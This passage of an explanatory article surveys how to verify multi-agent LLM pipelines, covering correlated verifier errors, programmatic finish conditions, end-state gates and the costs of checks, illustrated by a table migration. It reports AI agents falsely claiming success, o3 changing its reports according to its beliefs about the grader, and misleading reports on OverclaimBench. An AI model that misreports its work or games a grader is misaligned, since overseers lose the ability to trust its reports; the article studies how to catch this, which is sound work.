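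They also found a possible way to choose less similar models. They had the models answer open-ended prompts and measured how much a compression program could shorten one model's text by reusing patterns from another's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Shared errors barely varied with how closely the answers matched in meaning.

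Shared errors reduce the value of a panel of verifiers. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would be expected to be right on nearly 100%.

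Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. But other panels give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth 2.6.

A vote still beats one good model in some cases but not others. The shopping panel did better than any of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

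Results are slightly better for code, which is closer to the work of most pipelines. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority votes achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from at least two models, and 24–27% when they all came from one. Varying the prompt had almost no effect on whether programs failed the same tests.

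Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' programs failed on more distinctive sets of tests. The results may differ because the first study measured whether two wrong answers matched, and the second whether two programs failed on the same inputs. A developer therefore can't assume that upgrading both the worker and the verifier will make their errors more or less alike.

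### A verifier built on the worker's model

Suppose the worker and the verifier each make an error on a share p of cases, and their errors have a correlation of r. The chance that both are wrong on the same case is:

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If a model and its verifier are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.34 across model families and 0.53 within a family. With those correlations, both would be wrong 4.1% and 5.8% of the time, respectively. Choosing a verifier from another family would therefore remove about 30% of the joint errors, but there would still be about four times as many as if the errors were independent. The correlations come from labeling products, so these figures are only an illustration.

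Direct tests of verification support the same conclusion. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured a verifier's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the accuracy of all the answers it received. Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family than the model it checked, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

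One possible reason is that the worker has already done the same check. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When such a model acts as the verifier, it mostly repeats a check that has already missed the error.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) used questions about medical images to test whether models favor their own work. The verifiers didn't know which model had written an answer, but each was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. Removing the author's name from a report is therefore not enough to make a verifier independent.

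*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a reason to measure a verifier's miss rate on errors made by the worker it checks. A verifier can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the errors its worker tends to make.

Giving the verifier different evidence can help more than switching it to a different model. A verifier running another company's model could still be misled by the worker's "accepted" messages, but a query to the new server returns nine tables whichever model runs it.

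### The pipeline as an organization

Cemri and colleagues prefer to compare pipelines with organizations. Groups of capable people can fail badly when they are poorly organized. Research on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents, suggests that good structure can prevent this. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove all the failures in MAST.

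Their experiments with ChatDev give this some support. In ChatDev's simulated company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. When the researchers changed the roles to give the chief executive the final say, ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model and user requests. The sensor comparison would not have suggested this change, because sensors have no role specifications.

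The choice of model also affects how often a pipeline fails. With the same framework, MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system-design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of ChatDev's runs still failed after the changes. The experiments show that structure affects the results, but not that it matters more than the model.

The comparison also assumes that the reviewer and the worker are different people. Colleagues differ in training and experience, so they are less likely to overlook the same thing. A pipeline can use copies of one model for both roles, and the results on prompts and shared failures suggest that assigning the copies different roles will not make them much more independent.

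### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies when people can justifiably rely on a computer system, offers a vocabulary instead of an analogy. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define three terms that everyday language mixes up:

- A **failure** is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service.
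- An **error** is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A **fault** is the cause of an error. It is dormant until it produces one, and then it is active.

Suppose the copy queue silently drops very large tables. This fault stays dormant until someone tries to copy one. When the queue drops three of the twelve tables, the incomplete database is an error, and so is the statement "Migration complete" in the orchestrator's context. The failure occurs when the company receives the incomplete database as finished work. If the orchestrator counts the tables before delivery and has the missing three copied, the error does not lead to a failure.

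Avižienis and colleagues treat each component as a system in its own right, so a subagent that delivers a false report has failed, even though the pipeline has not yet failed and may still recover. They define trust as accepted dependence. An orchestrator that acts on a report trusts the subagent in this sense, whether or not it has reason to.

The definitions also cover bad specifications. If the company's request lists only nine tables, the pipeline can follow it exactly and still fail, because the request didn't describe what the company needed. The sensor comparison helps little here, since the report, the server and the assignment would all match.

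Wang and colleagues apply this vocabulary to agents and point out where older methods stop working. Ordinary software can check whether a stored record has changed, but a note reading "Migration complete" can pass that check and still be false. Ordinary software can also repeat a request safely by attaching an identifier that lets the receiver ignore duplicates. An agent's model writes the request again each time, perhaps in different words, so the receiver may treat it as new.

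### What each comparison predicts

A subagent's report, like a sensor reading, describes the moment it was made and may be out of date when it is used. Suppose a subagent correctly counts twelve tables on the new server, another job then removes three, and the orchestrator orders the deletion an hour later based on the original count. Every agent has reported truthfully and done its assigned work. The comparison implies that such accidents will still happen unless the orchestrator gets a fresh count just before the deletion.

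The organizational comparison predicts that results can change even when the models and the evidence stay the same. For example, the verifier that approved the gyms with "simulated" distances may have needed a rule requiring it to stop the work, rather than another measurement. The organizational comparison also accounts for reports that change with the reward. The sensor comparison does not, because an altimeter's reading doesn't depend on what the pilots want, whereas o3's behavior changed when its beliefs about the grader changed.

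The vocabulary of faults implies that a pipeline can have a perfect record and still be unsafe. A verifier that reads only completion reports is a fault from the first day, but it stays dormant until a subagent stops a migration early, after nine tables. To find the fault sooner, a developer has to submit an incomplete migration on purpose.

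## Which checks stop a false success, and what they cost

Suppose a developer deliberately submits an incomplete migration and the pipeline approves it. The developer can add a check before the work starts, while an agent is working, when one agent passes a result to another, or after the work is done. Earlier checks prevent more wasted work but have less to inspect.

### Before the work: a finish condition that a program can test

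The instruction "migrate the tables" doesn't define when the task is finished. A program can test a definition such as "all twelve tables exist on the new server, each with as many rows as the original."

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a planner model splits the task and writes pass criteria for each subtask before any agent starts on it. Criteria about format or calculation become short Python tests, and criteria that need judgment become instructions for a verifier model. A subtask passes only if it meets every criterion. After three failed attempts, the planner makes a new plan, and if the planning rounds run out, the system reports failure.

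The VeriMAP experiments used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks. They compared VeriMAP with a team that had no verifier and with one whose verifier received only the subtask's instructions and context.

| Tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Planner's criteria | GPT-4.1 working alone | Python tests run per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several articles | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% | 0.25 |
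| School mathematics | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% | 6.39 |
| Short programs | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% | 8.71 |
| Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% | 10.96 |
| Harder programs | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% | 14.15 |

The planner's criteria beat the general verifier by 12 points on the two sets with the most Python tests, and by 0.6 points on the set with almost none. This suggests that criteria help most when a program can test them, though harder tasks also lead to more retries and therefore more test runs.

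VeriMAP's extra cost was about a tenth of a cent per task, but it was barely better than GPT-4.1 alone on competition mathematics. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it did worse on the article questions than Claude Sonnet 4 alone, answering 64.6% correctly compared with 84.4%.

The criteria are also only as good as the planner's reading of the task.

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to protect this step. Their orchestrator has to copy each requirement word for word from the user's request and add a condition that a program can test. Ordinary code discards any requirement whose quotation isn't in the request, and later tests the final decision against every remaining condition. If the decision fails, an agent gets one chance to repair it, and the system withholds the decision if it fails again.

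The study also signs the list of requirements cryptographically, so that any change in transit can be detected. In the runs without an attacker, which are more relevant to ordinary mistakes, the small model Qwen3-8B handled 48 invented office tasks, such as setting access rights or payment schedules.

| Handoff and check | Correct decision | Decision that broke a requirement | Decision withheld |
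|---|---|---|---|
| Structured message, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Structured message, checked by a language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Signed requirement list, checked by a program | 43.8% | 14.6% | 39.6% |
| The same, with a correct list supplied by the researchers | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

The requirement list reduced bad decisions, mostly because the system withheld them, but it did not increase the share of correct ones. All the remaining bad decisions came from errors in the list, since the system issued none when the researchers supplied a correct list. The orchestrator had captured only about 85% of the requirements.

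With two other models and no attacker, the method did slightly worse than an unchecked structured message. The share of decisions that broke a requirement rose from 2.8% to 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% with gemma-4-12b. Each increase is only three tasks out of 36, so it may be due to chance. An unsigned version of the list lowered the share of correct decisions by 33 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b, a larger loss that is harder to dismiss. If a model already passes requirements on reliably, this check could cause more errors than it prevents.

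### During the work: who may end a run

Cemri and colleagues tested two repairs to ChatDev, the simulated software company, and two to a mathematics team built with AG2. In both systems, one repair changed the prompts and the other changed how the agents worked together.

ChatDev's new prompts gave the chief executive the final say and had the tester look for special cases instead of making only superficial checks. The other repair turned ChatDev's one-way sequence into a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied every review, or when the loop reached a maximum number of rounds. In their main text, Cemri and colleagues call this a check against the task's overall goal, but in their appendix they describe it as a review loop.

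AG2's new prompt had a section on verifying the solution. Its new arrangement had a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

| Version | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 89.75% | 89.00% | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New arrangement | 85.50% | 88.83% | 40.6% | 91.5% |

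ChatDev's reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6% are percentage points. Successes rose from 8 of 32 programs to 11 and 13. Two runs of an unchanged system could differ by that much. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the gains were 0.7 and 1.9 points.

The AG2 results are firmer because they come from 200 problems and six repetitions. The new prompt, which asks for a check, raised both models' scores by about five points. The new arrangement, which gives one agent sole authority to stop, clearly helped only GPT-4o, so it isn't reliably better than the prompt.

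In all these versions, a model still decided when the work was done. The IT-outage study by Jha and colleagues, which also applied MAST to diagnosis runs, gives that decision to a program. The program keeps a list of components to investigate. It takes one from the list, fetches its logs and measurements, and prompts the model to classify whether the component caused the outage, was affected by it or is healthy. If the answer changes the diagnosis, the program puts the neighboring components back on the list. The run ends when the list is empty or the budget runs out.

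Jha and colleagues tested the enforced procedure on 35 outages with three runs each, using a score out of 100 that rewards causes found in most of the runs. GPT-5.1's score rose from 8.6 to 86.1, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 74.3 to 92.1. The same procedure was much less effective when the models received it as written instructions, without the program to enforce it. GPT-5.1 then found 2.9% of the causes in most of its runs, and Gemini 3 Flash found none.

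The program also chose which evidence the model received and in what order, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the stop rule. Under the program's control, GPT-5.1 processed more than twice as much input, while Gemini 3 Flash processed about a third less.

An empty list means nothing remains to be investigated, but the diagnosis can still be wrong. If the program has found no cause by the end, it prompts the model for a best guess. An orchestrator therefore needs the reason the run ended as well as the answer. For the migration, the list would contain twelve table names, and the program would cross off a name only after counting that table's rows itself.

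### At the handoff: a gate that reads the end state

Suppose a hotel guest asks for a quiet room, and an agent finds the booking, replies politely and closes the support ticket without adding the request to the booking. Every tool call was valid, so a verifier that reviewed the calls one by one might find no error, and the guest would discover the failure at check-in.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a test environment that inspects the state an agent leaves behind. In Microsoft's introductory example, a request for a quiet room, the task starts with an open ticket and an empty list of special requests, and it defines the expected end state in advance. Its benchmark has 507 tasks from five business areas, and Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. *Agent-Diff* (2026) similarly compares the state of the system with a written specification of what should have changed, using 224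 tasks in scheduling, messaging, file management and project management. Such comparisons can also reveal changes that nobody asked for, such as a cancelled booking.

A gate at a handoff can use the same method. It queries the end state and lets the next agent start only if the result meets the finish condition. Singh and Pawar's gates let far fewer planted errors into the final report. The telecom customers who could test their own phone service may also have acted as gates.

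A gate needs three possible results for each condition: "passed", "failed" and "not checked". If the query to one table times out, "passed" would be false and "failed" might send a subagent to redo finished work. The gate can then combine the results with four rules:

1. If any condition failed, the work failed.
2. If none failed but the gate couldn't check at least one, the work is unchecked.
3. If every condition passed, the work passed.
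4. If there are no conditions, the work is unchecked.

The last rule is easy to forget. In most programming languages, testing whether every item on a list has passed returns "true" if the list is empty. If a planner wrote no criteria, this test would automatically approve its work.

A benchmark's designers know the right end state and control everything that can change it. In a company's database, however, other programs may add rows between the two counts, so the gate must either pause those changes briefly or compare both servers as they stood at the same time. The gate will also miss any error that the finish condition doesn't cover. For example, matching row counts don't show whether the new server's users still have the right permissions.

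### After the work: a verifier that has to show its evidence

Some results are too complex for a simple query. No single query can show that a program gives the right answer for every input, so the verifier has to design tests. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that must attach evidence to its verdict:

1. One model lists the claims in the agent's answer and trajectory before any test runs.
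2. Another model writes the conditions for accepting the work. It sees the task and basic facts about the starting state but not the agent's work, so the agent can't lower the standard.
3. A critic looks for bad work that the conditions would accept and good work that they would reject.
4. Other models choose a test for each condition, run it in a copy of the agent's final environment, and review the result.
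5. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict.

The program follows rules that no model can override. The agent's own record is not enough to pass a condition about the end state. A test that crashes or times out never counts as a pass, and only conclusive evidence can refute a claim.

The test used 445 recorded runs, five for each of 89 command-line tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The system had to choose the best run for each task. Its choice mattered on 36 tasks, where some runs had passed and others had failed. It chose a passing run on 30 of these, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model to score the transcripts. Most of that verifier's scores were close to 0.5, so tiny differences decided its choices.

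That comparison may favor the new system. A task counted as a success if a passing run was among the top-ranked runs, even if a failing run tied with it. Ties are more likely with a few verdict levels than with a fine-grained score.

The system still had six misses. In two tasks, it approved a failing run because its tests used the agent's own output as the standard. In one of these, the agent had repaired a database, and the verifier checked the contents against that repaired database. In two other tasks, the system rejected the only passing run because it read one phrase of the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive test.

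A stronger model corrected some errors, but it also approved the repaired database. In the migration, the same mistake would be to take the list of expected tables from the new server, because the check would then find all nine listed tables even if others were missing.

The system can also find faults that a benchmark's own tests miss. One agent's fast program for a matrix calculation passed the official tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the program's answer failed the task's condition.

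Sun and colleagues also ran the verifier while an agent was still working. On two of the three benchmarks, an agent that tried to stop without an approved result had to continue, up to three times.

| Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| Software vulnerabilities | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

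On Terminal-Bench, the agent with a verifier solved 16 tasks that the agent without one didn't, and failed six that the other solved. Each agent ran every task only once. Verification made the runs take about ten times as long, and the unverified agent didn't get the same extra time, so some of the gain may come from working longer.

Evidence doesn't help if the agent can ignore the verdict. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes that a program enforce every verdict and limit the number of retries. When the retries run out, the system gives no answer and names the check that failed, so the orchestrator receives either an answer that passed or the reason there is none.

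The pilot study used a small model and five questions that each required four linked facts. In ten runs without checks, the model kept searching until it hit a limit and never gave an answer. With program checks that cost nothing to run, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The second round of checked runs exactly repeated the first, so the result amounts to four correct answers on five questions.

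The verified version also blocked exact repeats of an action, and that alone may have prevented the endless searching. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of verification.

Across all versions, program checks produced eight of the nine corrections. A model that judged plans rejected all five it saw because they couldn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do. A model judge did catch one unfilled placeholder that all seven program checks had accepted as an answer. The researchers later found that three lines of code could catch the same fault. Other developers can also let a model look for new kinds of fault and write a program check for each one that recurs.

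Checks on individual steps can miss a fault in how the steps fit together. In one run with a plan, the second step identified the wrong navigator and the third built on that answer, but every step passed its own check. Similarly, all twelve tables could have the right number of rows even though some orders refer to customers missing from the copied customer table.

### Training models to report failure

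Developers can also reduce false reports by rewarding models for admitting failure. After o3, OpenAI trained models this way using impossible tasks. Every task in OverclaimBench was possible, so the misleading reports from GPT-5.6 models there don't show whether the training's effect wore off or never extended to possible tasks. Finding out would require testing successive models on both kinds of task.

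A simple model shows why such training is difficult. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for finished work and h points for an honest report of failure. A false report of success earns 1 point if the grader misses it and loses c points if the grader catches it, which happens with probability d. An honest report earns more on average when:

h > (1 − d) − d × c

which is the same as:

d > (1 − h) / (1 + c)

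Suppose a model earns 1 point when the grader accepts its report of success and 0.2 points when it admits failure. If a caught false report scores 0, the grader has to catch more than 80% of false reports for admitting failure to score better on average than lying. If a caught false report loses 1 point, catching more than 40% is enough. Keeping that penalty and raising the reward for admitting failure to 0.6 lowers the threshold to 20%, but finishing the work then earns only 0.4 points more than admitting failure, so a model may learn to give up on hard tasks.

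To catch that many false reports, the grader needs the same access to the end state as a gate does. The training also can't replace the gate, because an honest subagent can be wrong about what a copy queue has done.

### What checks cost

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of checking every action in 2,970 simulated airline and retail conversations. A verifier reviewed each action against the company's rules before it took effect, and the agent could revise a rejected action. The verifier did not check whether the agent had finished the task.

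Adding planning and verification multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8 but hardly changed the share of tasks completed. The largest fall, from 28.7% to 25.3%, is within the variation between repeated runs. The study therefore doesn't clearly show that checking lowers completion on long tasks, although its subtitle refers to a tradeoff that depends on task length.

Agents succeeded only slightly less often after a rejection than without one. They completed 18.7% of the runs in which the verifier rejected something and no other error occurred, compared with 21.3% of the runs with no rejections or errors. Sah and colleagues emphasize the low success rate after a rejection, but it mostly reflects the two small models, which struggled with these tasks from the start.

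In 28 runs, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row within one turn. It gave the same reason each time, so more retries would probably not have helped. The harness then carried out the last proposal anyway. Carrying out a rejected proposal avoids a stalled conversation, but it would be a bad rule for actions such as deleting tables.

Wrongly rejected work is another cost, and it grows as a developer adds gates. If each of k gates independently rejects a share f of good work, the share of good work that passes them all is:

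P(good work passes) = (1 − f)ᵏ

If five gates each reject 5% of good work, about 77% of it gets through on the first attempt. Strict checks can reject much more. Chen and colleagues tried adding tests of the requirement list before signing it, to stop an attacker from corrupting the list. These tests rejected 45.8% of legitimate requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b.

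Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the damage it prevents. As before, let p be the share of work that is bad and m the share of bad work that the check misses. If L is the damage from one bad result, C the cost of one check and R the cost of redoing good work, the check pays for itself when:

p × (1 − m) × L > C + (1 − p) × f × R

In the earlier example, the better verifier caught 18 of the 20 bad migrations in every 100 and wrongly rejected four good ones. If a check costs $1 and redoing a migration costs $50, checking all 100 and redoing the four good ones costs $300. The checks pay for themselves if each bad migration caught would have done more than about $17 of damage. Losing three company tables would do far more damage than that, but a misspelled note in a log would probably do less.

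### The twelve tables again

The invented migration doesn't need a team of verifier models. It needs a few queries and a rule about who may delete a table.

1. Before the work starts, a program reads the table names from the old server and compares them with the company's request. Both list the same twelve. If the request listed only nine, the program would ask the company about the other three.
2. The subagent copies nine tables and reports "Migration complete." The harness records only that the subagent has stopped.
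3. The harness pauses changes to both databases and counts the rows of each table on both servers. Nine pairs of counts match, so those tables pass. The other three tables don't exist on the new server, so they fail.
4. The orchestrator receives twelve results instead of one sentence, and assigns a subagent to copy the three missing tables.
5. Just before deletion, the harness pauses changes and counts all twelve again. It deletes an old table only if the new copy of that table has passed.

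The last rule protects the company even if the program that compares the lists fails. A table that nobody assigned would have no passing result, so the harness would not delete the original. The deletion tool has to enforce this rule itself, because if the rule is only an instruction in the orchestrator's prompt, the orchestrator can still order the deletion by mistake.

The counts take little computing time, though the pause may be inconvenient for a busy database. The counts would also miss some faults, because two tables can have the same number of rows but different contents, for example if the copy cut off long addresses. The harness could detect that by comparing checksums, short values that almost always change when the data changes, for each table on the two servers. It could also test whether every order still refers to an existing customer.

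If a configuration error points both connections to the old server, every count and checksum will match, whatever the new server contains. To find this fault, the developer can remove one table from a test copy and confirm that the gate reports it missing. The company can also rename the old tables and keep them for a week before deleting them, so that it can still reverse a fault the gate misses.
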